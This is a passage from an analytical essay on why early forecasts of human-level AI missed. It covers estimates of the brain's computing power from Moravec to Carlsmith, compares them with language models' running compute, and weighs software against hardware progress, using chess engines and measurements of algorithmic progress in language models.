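The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg commented on Moravec's article in the same 1998 discussion as Hanson. He thought the brain estimates looked fairly robust overall, but he called the step from retina to brain very uncertain. The retina is highly optimised and unusually regular, and it has to be flat to work, which increases the distances between its cells. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, is a dense three-dimensional network and might do significantly more computing.

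Sandberg also wanted to scale by neurons rather than volume. He estimated that the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, or 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's figure might be ten or a hundred times too small. This looks like a slip, because multiplying by 1,000 or 10,000 instead of 100,000 gives 10^12 to 10^13, so on this argument Moravec's figure is too large.

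His other calculation does give a higher estimate. He grouped the 30 billion cells of the cortex into columns of about 100 neurons, which makes roughly 10^8 columns. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are 10^14 links between them. He assumed that each link carries 100 spikes (brief electrical pulses from neurons) per second and that a computer needs one instruction per spike. That gives 10^16 ops, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Without rounding, there are 3 × 10^8 columns, and since the number of links grows with the square of the number of columns, the answer is nearly 10^17.

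Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical, and said he would use another structure if he had a convincing software equivalent for it. He still defended scaling by volume. Evolution can produce two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, using the same amount of material and energy, so he expected brains to get the most computation out of each unit of volume. He thought the 10^14 estimate could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computation into it than into average brain tissue. But the estimate could also be too low, because the rest of the brain doesn't need to be transparent, which may have allowed better designs there.

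Moravec rejected the column count on principle, because a program can reach the same result as a piece of tissue in far fewer steps than the tissue has spikes. He said the final computation matters, "not the fuss in doing it". Another commentator, Paul Hughes, argued that microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons, might raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Moravec similarly replied that he had started from what the whole retina does, so his figure already covered every mechanism involved, unless the retina does something that nobody suspects.

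Functional estimates have the advantage that they can be made without knowing which parts of a neuron matter. But they depend on knowing what job the tissue does, and neuroscientists still don't know that for most of the brain.

### Kurzweil, Bostrom and the firing rate

Kurzweil added two more functional estimates in 2005. Lloyd Watts, who had written software that imitates the brain's hearing regions, estimated that locating sounds as well as a person does takes 10^11 ops. The regions responsible contain at least 0.1% of the brain's neurons, so Kurzweil multiplied by 1,000 and got 10^14. This is a ceiling, because a larger share of neurons would mean a smaller multiplier. The second estimate came from a University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. The simulation needed about 10^8 ops, or 10^4 per neuron, which gives 10^15 for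 10^11 neurons.

Kurzweil thought the agreement between these results supported the approach, and he adopted 10^16 as a cautious working figure. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all of the estimates start from regions that handle sensation or movement and assume that the rest of the brain does a similar amount of work per neuron or per gram. If that assumption is wrong, all of the estimates are wrong.

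Bostrom got his high figure of 10^17 (2.5 × 10^17 before rounding) by counting the signals that synapses carry, at an average of 100 per second each, and treating each bit in a signal as one operation. He thought the true value couldn't be much higher and might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. He also considered whether a simulation would need finer timing, to the nearest millisecond, which would take ten times as much computing power, but he kept his figure because he suspected his other inputs were too high.

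At least one estimate was wrong. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence on how often neurons fire and settled on an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, not 100. He gave most weight to studies of energy use. In one of these, from 2003, Peter Lennie estimated that neurons in the cortex average 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie calculated that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, and an average of 13 would use more than the whole body.

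Kurzweil's synapse-based estimates have the same problem. He assumed each connection carries 200 signals per second because it takes five milliseconds to reset, but that is the maximum rate, not the average. The next table shows the old estimates recalculated at one signal per second, the top of Carlsmith's range.

| Estimate | Connections | Signals per second | Operations per signal | Original result | At one signal per second |
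|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, high figure | 5 × 10^14 | 100 | 5 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 10^14 | 200 | 1 | 2 × 10^16 | 10^14 |
| Kurzweil, 2005, neuron-level | 10^14 | 200 | 1,000 | 2 × 10^19 | 10^17 |

This correction lowers Kurzweil's 2001 figure to exactly Moravec's and removes most of the gap between Moravec's and Bostrom's. It affects Sandberg's column count less, because a column of 100 neurons that each fire once a second produces 100 spikes a second.

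The last row is the 10^19 (after rounding) that Kurzweil thought one might need to copy a particular person's mind. He allowed 1,000 calculations per signal to capture complicated interactions in the dendrites, the branches through which a neuron receives its inputs. He considered this an upper bound.

Bostrom reached a similar number from the Blue Brain project, which planned to simulate 10,000 neurons in real time on a computer running at 22.8 × 10^12 FLOP/s, or 2.28 × 10^9 FLOP/s per neuron. At that rate, his whole-brain total of 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s covers about 9 × 10^9 neurons, less than a tenth of the 10^11 in his original estimate. With 10^11 neurons, the total would be 2.3 × 10^20 FLOP/s. He may have been thinking of the cortex, which has 10 to 20 billion neurons and was the part that Blue Brain planned to model, but he wrote "the entire brain". Both totals are based on the speed of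 the project's computer, not on a measurement of what the simulation needed. Bostrom said that a successful simulation would only establish an upper bound.

### Estimates since 2008

In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain in software closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. According to Carlsmith's summary, the computing power needed depends almost entirely on the level of detail. It is 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons, 10^18 for a network of individual spiking neurons, 10^25 for the chemistry inside cells, and 10^43 for the behaviour of single molecules. In an informal poll at a workshop, the consensus seemed to be that the necessary level of detail would take between 10^18 and 10^25 FLOP/s, though attendees of such a workshop aren't a representative sample.

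The hardware requirements for emulating a brain are still "radically uncertain", according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), because nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful copy needs. But the forecasters wanted to know when a machine could do what people do, and a machine might do that without resembling a brain.

Carlsmith's report addresses that question more directly. He consulted more than 30 experts and used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

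Carlsmith put the most weight on a refined version of the synapse count, which he called the mechanistic method. The brain has 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and at 0.1 to 1 spikes per second they receive 10^13 to 10^15 spikes per second. The simplest model needs one FLOP per spike, to add the connection's strength to the receiving neuron's voltage. He allowed up to 100, to cover more complicated synapses and learning, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Working out when each neuron fires takes a similar amount of computation, since there are 10^11 neurons and each needs between 100 and a million FLOP/s, depending on the model. He expected other kinds of signalling, such as chemicals that drift between cells, to add little, because most of them are slower or less precise.

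Carlsmith put less trust in the functional method, which is Moravec's. Simple models of the retina predict its output quite well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister reported one whose predictions had an 80% correlation with the real output, compared with 85% to 90% between the cells' own responses to repeated showings of the same film. But some researchers have modeled the retina with deep neural networks, which need at least 10^7 FLOP/s per cell. For the retina's million output cells, that would come to 10^13 FLOP/s, ten thousand times Moravec's figure, although one network can share work between many cells. Carlsmith took the deep network models as very weak evidence for a higher estimate.

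Carlsmith's third method sets an upper limit from energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and the brain's 20 watts could power roughly 10^22 erasures per second. He didn't consider the argument airtight, but thought matching the brain was unlikely to take more computing power than such limits allow. The fourth method compares how fast brains and computers move signals. AI Impacts had used it to estimate 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s, a range Carlsmith reported without checking.

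Overall, he thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. These are estimates of how much would be enough. He explained that counting the bricks in an old bridge shows how many are enough to build one, but a better design might use far fewer.

The most striking evidence for a much higher number comes from a 2020 study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, who trained a deep neural network to predict the output of a detailed computer simulation of a single cortical neuron. The network needed seven layers with 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculated that it performs about 10 million multiply-and-add steps per simulated millisecond, or 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 2 × 10^21 FLOP/s, twenty million times Moravec's figure. The network had to be this large mainly because of one kind of receptor. When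 the researchers removed that receptor's effects from the simulation, a small network with a single hidden layer was enough.

Carlsmith found the result suggestive but not strong. It came from a single unpublished study, and the researchers thought a smaller network might do the same job. They also trained the network to match the neuron's voltage and the exact timing of its spikes, which the brain may not need. More fundamentally, the computing needed to predict something is different from the useful computing it does. For example, a hurricane can't do the work of the supercomputer needed to predict it. The researchers proposed a good test, teaching a real neuron to recognise handwritten digits. If it could learn to, the case for a high estimate would be much stronger.

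Another argument is that dendrites can't add much computation, because their branches merge on the way to the cell body, so the number of extra processing steps can't exceed the number of inputs. In Carlsmith's example, a neuron with 1,000 inputs takes 1,010 FLOP per update if the dendrites do nothing, and 1,120 if ten branches each process 100 inputs first. Even with as many branches as inputs, the total rises only about elevenfold. The argument is weaker if a program has to update the branches every millisecond but updates synapses only when a spike arrives. Dendrites could then multiply the total by 100 or 1,000. Updating every synapse each millisecond, as some brain simulations do, would also raise the baseline to between 10^17 and 10^18.

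Estimates from 2025 and 2026 haven't narrowed the range. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives 8.6 × 10^16 to 1.7 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and 6.2 × 10^18 by a second method. The first range assumes that neurons fire 1,000 to 2,000 times per second, the maximum rate if each fired again as soon as it recovered. Kurzweil made a milder version of the same mistake. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the total computing available to a civilisation, uses 10^16 and notes that there is no canonical figure, because the result depends on which brain events are counted as operations. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10^15 and raises it to about 3 × 10^16 for the hardest tasks, reasoning that the brain is highly efficient. It allows for a 100-fold error in either direction.

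### The running compute of current models

The forecasters had no machine with broad intellectual abilities to measure. Large language models now provide one. A model of this kind produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and for each token every parameter in use takes part in about one multiplication and one addition:

running compute ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens per second

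The largest artificial networks have roughly 10^11 to 10^12 parameters, according to *Hostages* (2026). Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the active number can be well below the total. AI companies rarely publish either number for their strongest models, so the table covers a range of assumptions. All results are in FLOP/s.

| Active parameters | 10 tokens per second | 100 tokens per second | 1,000 tokens per second |
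|---|---|---|---|
| 10^11 | 2 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 | 2 × 10^14 | 2 × 10^15 |

For a single conversation, 100 tokens per second is a reasonable assumption, and it is many times faster than anyone talks. At that speed, running the model takes between one-fifth and two times Moravec's 10^14, and at most one-fifth of Carlsmith's 10^15. The formula leaves out the computation needed to refer back to earlier text, which grows with the length of the text, so the true figure is somewhat higher for long documents.

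By this measure, Blue Gene/L could do arithmetic fast enough in 2005 to run a model like today's. It probably also had enough memory. Kurzweil gave its planned storage as around 100 terabytes, and 10^12 parameters at two bytes each take up two terabytes. Moving data between its many thousands of processors might have slowed the model down badly. But nobody had such a model, and producing one takes far more computing than running it.

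The comparison doesn't measure the brain, though, because models and brains do different work. A brain processes sight, sound and touch, controls a body in real time, and keeps learning as it does so. A model that writes text does little of this, so its running compute is poor evidence of what the robots that Moravec mainly cared about would need. The computing power a machine needs to match a brain also varies enormously from task to task. Moravec rated people at below a millionth of a MIPS for general-purpose calculation, so even the earliest electronic computers beat them at arithmetic, but this proved nothing about the brain's total computing power. Writing and reasoning in text could be another area where machines have an unusual advantage, although it is a far broader one.

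Comparing speeds can also mislead when a model works on a problem for much longer than a conversation lasts, or when many copies work at once. In these cases it is better to compare total operations. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14 operations per second, a brain does 3.6 × 10^17 operations in an hour. With that many operations, a model with 10^11 active parameters could generate 1.8 million tokens, and one with 10^12 could generate 180,000. If a system uses more operations than this on a problem that takes a person an hour, it uses more than the person's brain would by Moravec's estimate, even if each copy runs at a modest speed.

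### How much of the miss this explains

Moravec's failed forecast for the 1980s rested on a brain estimate of about 10^12 ops, which he later judged to be a hundred times too low. A better estimate might have made him more cautious, but the forecast would have failed even if the estimate had been right, because computers didn't reach 10^12 ops in time. The fastest supercomputer was only slightly above that level in December 1997.

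Whether a low brain estimate explains the lack of human-level AI in 2005 depends on how low it was. If Carlsmith's 10^15 is right, supercomputers matched the brain in 2008 instead of 2005, which hardly matters. If Bostrom's 10^17 is right, they matched it in 2018, and a low estimate would account for the first thirteen years without human-level AI. The single-neuron study's 2 × 10^21 would explain the whole delay, since no computer comes close to it, but it would be surprising that models can write software and hold expert-level conversations with less than a millionth of that speed. For intellectual work of this kind, 10^14 ops was probably not much too low, and a low brain estimate explains little or none of the delay. For perception and movement, an error of a factor of ten to a thousand is still quite possible.

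## Did the forecasters neglect software?

The forecasters considered software, but they were mostly wrong about where it would come from. Bostrom and Kurzweil both wrote that fast hardware would not be enough for human-level AI, and both expected neuroscience to supply the rest. Today's working programs came instead from training large neural networks on huge amounts of data, and some of the most important ideas behind them bring large gains only with far more computing than AI researchers had in 2005. Moravec was closer to the truth, because he thought better software would follow from faster computers, but he too expected a different kind of software.

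### What each forecaster expected

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser, thought existing computers were fast enough and AI lacked only theory. Moravec recalled him joking that the missing breakthroughs would take two Newtons and three Einsteins. If McCarthy was right, AI depended on breakthroughs nobody could forecast, and hardware trends could not predict when it would arrive. Moravec expected researchers to find the algorithms by trial and error, which faster computers would speed up. He thought the amount of trial and error was manageable because evolution had produced intelligence in at most about 10^18 survival experiments, counting the failures, and engineers had already made much of the same progress.

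Moravec did not expect the result to be a large neural network. In the 1998 discussion with Hanson and others, he wrote that control and learning programs specialised for particular situations seemed much better for robots. He argued that the brain had to rely on masses of very slow components, which a robot with a fast processor did not need. He expected the robot industry to pay for the work and eventually to become much bigger than the information industry of the time. The user of an ordinary computer can handle the hard parts of a problem, but a robot has to see and move for itself, so each small improvement in AI would help sell robots.

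Bostrom began with the approaches he thought would fail. One was Cyc, an encyclopaedia-like database of facts and rules that a team had been entering by hand for more than a decade. Another was backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, which compares a network's output with the right answer and works backwards to adjust each connection. Bostrom wrote that it worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons but "doesn't scale well", because training time rises dramatically with size. It also needs a correct answer for every output, and he couldn't see where these would come from except in a few well-defined tasks.

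He therefore looked to the brain for a better learning method. One candidate was Hebbian learning, which doesn't need to be given correct answers and might scale better. He thought it would have to be combined with learning from rewards. He guessed that the brain uses very few learning rules, perhaps two or three.

Bostrom's guess that neuroscience needed only fifteen years also depended on how much of the brain's wiring is inborn. If every mental ability relied on its own complicated inherited circuit, researchers would have to work out each one. He cited evidence against this. When researchers rerouted visual signals into the hearing region of newborn ferrets' brains, it became sensitive to visual features, and people blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. He concluded that most of the cortex starts out as a general-purpose learning system, and that engineers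 might need to know fairly little about the brain to build something similar.

Bostrom also argued that AI's stagnation in the 1970s and 1980s was no evidence against its future success, because researchers' computers had been stuck at about 10^6 ops and better hardware would remove the cause of the failure. But this shows only that slow hardware was enough to cause the failure. Other obstacles could have remained after the hardware improved, including one he had just described, the lack of a learning method that scaled.

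Kurzweil gave software even more weight. In his 2005 book, as AI Impacts quotes it, he called understanding the software of intelligence "even more critical" than having the hardware. He expected this understanding to arrive in time because the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and researchers quickly turned new data into working models. AI Impacts pointed out that he never measured software progress in years or compared it with hardware progress. His evidence was about the growth of data, which can double every year even if understanding grows more slowly.

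### Hanson's objection about knowledge

Moravec's main evidence that AI progress follows hardware came from chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition, which had all improved as computers got faster. Hanson replied that many AI researchers had long avoided these fields because they seemed limited by processor speed. They had instead chosen problems they thought were limited by how much their programs knew, and they blamed slow progress on the amount of knowledge people would have to encode. If those researchers were right, Moravec had picked his examples from the fields where his theory was most likely to hold.

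Moravec answered that McCarthy and the AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had made a giant mistake in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He wrote that most intuition is unconscious and needs trillions of operations per second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up acquiring that knowledge. Moravec didn't answer directly. He granted that other bottlenecks would appear if a few researchers suddenly received 10^14 ops, but said that computing power determined the pace of progress "under current circumstances".

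They also argued over why AI researchers hadn't simply used bigger machines. Moravec said that the field had never been able to afford a serious supercomputer, and that cheaper substitutes had disappointed. In 1992 he spent a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, which made a computer with thousands of small processors, and tried about half a dozen ways of running his robot program on one with 4,096 processors. Communication delays kept it to about 40 MIPS, roughly twice the speed of his 20 MIPS desktop computer.

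Giving the equipment of 99% of AI laboratories to the other 1% would have made each remaining researcher's computer 100 times as powerful, a lead of about seven years. But Moravec thought the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90%. Hanson replied that, by Moravec's own logic, progress would have sped up even with that cut.

Moravec tried to settle the matter with a model of the trade-off between researchers and hardware. In it, 1,000 researchers succeed in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers have adequate hardware in year 14. In an intermediate case, seven-eighths of the researchers lose their jobs, and the remaining 125 could succeed in year 17 if they can do all the work. Hanson said the model was incomplete because it left out how many trials AI would take, what each would cost, and how the number of trials depended on the number of researchers. He noted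 that if adding researchers caused no inefficiency, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

This objection applies to all the brain-equivalent forecasts. A hardware date shows when each trial becomes affordable, but not how many trials are needed. Moravec had good reasons to think a few people with supercomputers would not be enough, but he had no estimate of what would be enough.

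Later events partly support both Hanson and Moravec on knowledge. Today's language models needed enormous amounts of it, as Hanson's argument suggested, but they learned it by processing text instead of having people encode it by hand. More computing therefore overcame a problem that had seemed to be limited by knowledge, as Moravec had hoped. This worked only because people had by then put trillions of words online, which Moravec could not have predicted from his hardware charts.

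### Lanier, Allen and Kurzweil's replies

In *One Half a Manifesto*, published on the website Edge in 2000, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier attacked the idea that software would improve along with hardware. He argued that software had something like a reverse Moore's law, growing slower and more bloated as processors got faster. Ten years earlier, a program on his laptop had taken about an hour to index his files. His new laptop was far faster, but indexing took all night. He had many more files, and disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of the connections to disks. For many problems, doubling the size of the problem also much more than doubles the work.

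Lanier also complained that software is brittle, because a small error can stop a whole program. He mocked colleagues who hoped that a neural network would grow "huge and fast enough" to have a moment of insight. He saw no evidence that Moore's law could overcome these problems without further intellectual achievements that nobody could foresee.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) replied that software was also improving exponentially. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. By 2001, $50 bought a better one with 100,000 words. He estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while hardware price-performance doubled every year. The speech example doesn't really answer Lanier, since much of the gain may have come from faster computers. And at Kurzweil's rates, programmers would become only about 25 times as productive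 between 2001 and 2029, while hardware price-performance would grow more than 200-million-fold, so better programming tools could not be his main source of intelligent software.

That source was the brain, and Kurzweil expected detailed models of its several hundred regions within thirty years. He pointed out that Lloyd Watts's hearing software already covered more than a dozen of them. He thought the resulting programs need not be brittle, because methods such as neural networks organise themselves and can behave in ways their designers did not specify. In *The Singularity*, a talk from about the same time, he acknowledged that the software was more controversial than the hardware, and that the hardware alone would be only "an extremely fast calculator".

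Ten years later Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, attacked the neuroscience more directly. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* sets out his argument that human-level AI needs software, which can be obtained in three ways: understanding the brain scientifically, copying one, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought none of them would succeed by 2045. Understanding the brain runs into what he called a complexity brake, where each advance reveals a further level that is harder to understand. Copying a brain requires much of the same understanding, and AI research seemed far from creating an equivalent on its own.

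*Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, reprints parts of the exchange. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design can't contain more information than the genome, which he put at only tens of millions of bytes after removing repetitions. The brain's 100 trillion connections must therefore come from a fairly small number of patterns repeated many times, plus learning. This is a good argument that the design is compact, but a weak one that anyone will find it soon, because a short program can be very hard to guess from its output.

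AI Impacts thought that Allen hadn't offered enough evidence either, because slow progress towards a distant goal doesn't show that the goal won't be reached by a particular date. Allen was closer to right about neuroscience. But both men treated brain research as the main issue, and progress was fastest on the third of Allen's routes.

### What the brain simulations delivered

Blue Brain tested the neuroscience route on a small scale. According to Bostrom, the project aimed in 2005 to finish a column of 10,000 simulated neurons within two to three years and to simulate a whole brain later. In 2009 its director, Henry Markram, said that building a human brain in ten years was possible. In 2015 Markram and his colleagues published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons in a third of a cubic millimetre of rat cortex in the journal *Cell*. The simulation reproduced some patterns of electrical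 activity found in real tissue, but it did not learn to do anything useful. The project ended in 2024.

The European Union's Human Brain Project, which Markram helped found, was much larger. It ran from 2013 to 2023 and cost about €600 million. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising its direction and management, and it moved away from its original aim of simulating a whole human brain. The project produced detailed brain atlases and a shared computing platform, which neuroscientists use, but no simulated human brain.

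Brain emulation is still at an early stage. In 2024 researchers finished a wiring diagram of the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has more than half a million times as many, and by the end of 2026 nobody had made a faithful copy of one. Bostrom's guess of 2012 and Kurzweil's 2005 forecast of effective models for most of the brain by about 2025 were both wrong, at least if the models have to be good enough to build an AI from.

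The forecasts depended on these projects producing algorithms by a certain date, so the projects' results are a fair test of the forecasts. They are not a fair measure of what neuroscience achieved, because many of the scientists involved wanted to understand the brain or treat its diseases.

### The software that worked

Backpropagation, which Bostrom had set aside, turned out to scale. Developers still use it to train the largest language models. He was right that it gets expensive. The number of operations needed to train a language model is roughly

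training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Developers now increase the training text in proportion to the size of the network, so the computing needed for training grows with the square of the size. A network 1,000 times larger takes about a million times as much. Bostrom treated this as a reason to look for another method, but more computing could also solve the problem.

He also worried about where the correct answers would come from. For language models, they come from the text itself. A developer hides the next word, has the network predict it, and uses the actual word as the correct answer. This turns almost any document into training material without anyone labeling it.

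Neuroscience may still deserve some of the credit. Artificial neural networks were loosely inspired by the brain, and Bostrom had said that an AI could use the brain's basic principles without being biologically realistic. His belief that one flexible learning system could acquire many abilities from rich data has also held up well. But he expected researchers to discover the brain's own learning rules first. He described backpropagation as biologically unrealistic and rejected it, yet progress came from using it in networks too large for him to test.

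Moravec was wrong in a different way, because he thought AI would have to develop through increasingly capable robots, as animals evolved from simple nervous systems to complex ones. Instead, models learned to write and reason from text while robots still struggled with much of the physical work that people do easily.

### Old and new chess programs

One can find out how much software depends on hardware by running new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. Chess is convenient for this because its old programs still exist and the Elo rating is a common measure of players' strength.

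Paul Christiano described a comparison of software and hardware progress in chess in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay. He asked what it would have taken to win the 1995 World Computer Chess Championship, which the program Fritz won. A team with the algorithms of a modern engine, Stockfish 8, could have won with about one-fiftieth of the compute. A team with modern hardware could have won for far less than a thousandth of the cost. Over about twenty years, the software gain works out to one doubling every three and a half years, and the hardware gain to at least one every two years.

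Better software instead looks far more important than extra computing if the target is the strength that programs had reached by 2015. Christiano noted that old algorithms basically can't reach it, because extra computing helps them less and less. Even with perfect data, then, the share of chess progress that came from software would depend on the target strength.

Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, suggested a rough formula for this pattern:

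playing strength = log(log(compute)) + time

The second term represents software, which improves steadily. If compute grows exponentially, its logarithm grows in proportion to time. The yearly gain from hardware then shrinks as 1/t while the gain from software stays at 1, so hardware dominates at first and software later. Steiner left out all the constants and warned that other problems might behave differently.

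*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, a post by Hippke, shows how hard it is to measure large gaps in playing strength. Hippke ran 1,000 games between Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, and a recent version of Stockfish, and Stockfish won them all. Their ratings predict one draw for Rebel in about 2,200 games. When a program loses every game, the results don't show how much faster it would need to run to match its opponent.

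Hippke then compared versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021. Good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast over that period. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to match the newer one. With eight times as much, it closed 30% to 50% of the gap, depending on which ratings he used. He concluded that algorithms explained 50% to 70% of the progress. Measured in doublings, software contributed five and hardware three, which gives software a similar share of a little over 60%. Hippke tested only very fast games, and the newer version used a neural network, which took compute to train. Christiano had chosen Stockfish 8 to avoid that complication.

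*Measuring hardware overhang*, also by Hippke, has the most impressive result for software. A recent version of Stockfish running on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer plays as well as the supercomputer Deep Blue did when it beat Kasparov in 1997. So for chess, McCarthy had a point that existing computers could have done much better with programs nobody had yet written.

But Stockfish's developers created those programs partly by having new versions play old ones, on computers much faster than those of 1994. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has written on AI forecasting, noted in the comments on Yudkowsky's essay that more computing power helps people develop software as well as run it, because they can do more experiments and refine how chess programs judge positions. Developers may therefore need newer machines to create a program that can run on an old one.

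The balance between software and hardware was different again for SAT solvers, programs that determine whether some combination of true and false values satisfies a set of logical conditions. Gwern lists a 2020 comparison in which their performance had risen about 2.5-fold since 2000, with software and hardware contributing about equally. New software on old computers did slightly better than old software on new ones.

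### How fast language-model software improves

AI researchers use "algorithmic progress" to mean the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI and colleagues, estimated from hundreds of models that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, developers could match the previous year's models each year with about 2.7 times less compute.

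By this estimate, software became about 22,000 times more efficient over roughly a decade, while developers increased physical training compute about ten-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, where equal ratios count equally, software contributed nearly 40% of the combined increase. Ho concluded that software had mattered less than the growth in compute, but its contribution was still substantial.

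Later estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measured the fall in the price of using openly available models, excluding the part due to cheaper hardware. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combined many tests into one scale of ability and used two families of Meta's Llama models as reference points. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute that any model had used to reach a given level. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho reviewed the evidence and gave his best guess.

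| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| *The Price of Progress* | about 3-fold | none given here |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 4- to 8-fold | 1 to 10 |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | the range itself |
| Epoch AI | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

These estimates do not all measure the same thing. The price of using a model can fall without training becoming more efficient, and a developer catching up can learn from a stronger existing model. Ho also listed weaknesses in his own earlier study. It assumed that all laboratories had equally good software at any given time, and the researcher Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower. A gain of several-fold a year still seems likely, because quite different methods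 support it.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain. They trained small language models, removed one improvement at a time and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most improvements saved less than half the compute. Together, the improvements they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain over an older type of network, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with estimates from other papers included, the total was less than 100-fold.

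They found a likely explanation when they varied the scale. The LSTM, an older type of network, processes text one word at a time. Since 2017 developers have largely replaced it with the Transformer, which can process the words of a passage in parallel. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a modern Transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a better level.

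A simple formula shows how this can happen. Let f(C) be the advantage of a new method, so that it matches the old method's performance at compute C while using only C ÷ f(C). If error falls as a power of compute, with exponent a for the old method and a larger exponent b for the new one, then

f(C) is proportional to C^(1 − a/b)

The advantage grows with compute as long as both trends continue. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports a Transformer advantage of about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17, so it roughly doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

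The second change that depended on scale was a better recipe for using compute. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute to enlarge the network and the rest to train on more text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, showed that developers should increase both equally. The two recipes perform about equally well at the sizes tested in 2020, but the older one falls behind at larger sizes. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to the training compute of 2023 and could account for a 3,360-fold gain. The switch to Transformers contributed a factor of 352 and the new recipe a factor of 3.7, which together make up 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

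If this is right, much of what looks like a steady stream of inventions is the growing benefit of two of them. It also undermines the idea of a single rate of software progress. If developers used more compute each year but nobody invented anything, software could still appear to improve every year when compared with LSTMs, but not when compared with the Transformer.

The evidence for this is only suggestive. The networks in the scaling experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, while the conclusions concern models trained with about 10^23. The trends could change between those scales. The experiments also leave out improvements in training data, which Ho suspects account for much of the progress. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a larger one, kept 97% of the larger model's performance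 using 3% of the training compute. Ho also noted that models had recently improved a good deal without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale does.

Other work has found both kinds of progress. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* divides improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help little or even do harm when compute is low. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* looked at speedruns, in which people compete to train a small language model to a set standard as fast as possible. Changes to network design contributed most, and most of the progress on a medium-sized version of the contest came from scaling up ideas from the small one. So people can still discover some useful improvements with little compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* considered whether the rate of progress depends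 on scale, but had too little data to test it.

### What kind of error it was

Two readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about how closely software progress follows hardware progress. Mark Xu, an AI alignment researcher, suggested that each algorithm improves with more computing power only up to a point, and that new algorithms mainly raise that point. On this view, researchers find suitable software fairly soon after the hardware for it appears. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, doubted that the pattern could be so regular across very different algorithms. She asked whether any amount of computing power would let a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program built on simple scripted rules, compete with GPT-3, a 2020 large language model.

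Kosoy's example shows that hardware can't replace invention. Someone had to think of the Transformer, and no computer could have made scripted rules do what it does. But the experiments with small models support a weaker form of Xu's view. A researcher who had thought of the Transformer but had only a 1990s computer would have seen a modest improvement over existing methods, and could easily have dismissed it. Bostrom was in much the same position with backpropagation, because the only evidence he had was how it performed on small networks.

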